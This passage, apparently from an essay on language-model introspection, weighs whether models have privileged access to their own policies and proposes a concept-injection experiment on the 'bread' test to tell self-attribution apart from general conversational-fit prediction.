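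*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) argues instead that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their dispositions to respond in certain ways. Even if this is true, it supports self-modelling more than access to past states, because a model that knows its policy well could use that knowledge to recompute what it would have said. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) treats privileged access as unsettled and suggests testing for it by training a second model to predict the first model's answers. If the second model did equally well, the first would have no advantage over an observer.

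Another sceptical argument is that a model could disown "bread" by using a mechanism for predicting what any speaker would say after an odd remark. A model that learns to predict human conversations benefits from tracking whether each remark fits what came before, because people often apologise for or explain remarks that don't. For example, someone who posts a string of random letters may add that a cat walked across the keyboard. Reusing an old prediction to check whether a remark fits saves computation, and the model need not treat that prediction as its own.

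The mechanism's origin doesn't settle whether it gives self-knowledge. Carruthers thinks people understand themselves with abilities they also use on others, and he still calls the result self-knowledge. But the argument does suggest a useful experiment. Lindsey lists as an open question whether models tie certain internal states to the assistant they speak for rather than to the user. An experimenter could put the stray "bread" in the user's message, ask the model whether the user meant it, and then repeat the test after adding the concept of bread to the model's states just before the word. If the model then judged the user's "bread" intentional as readily as it does its own, the mechanism would be tracking what fits the conversation, whoever is speaking. If the added concept changed the judgment only for the model's own turn, that would be some evidence that the model treats the earlier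 state as its own.
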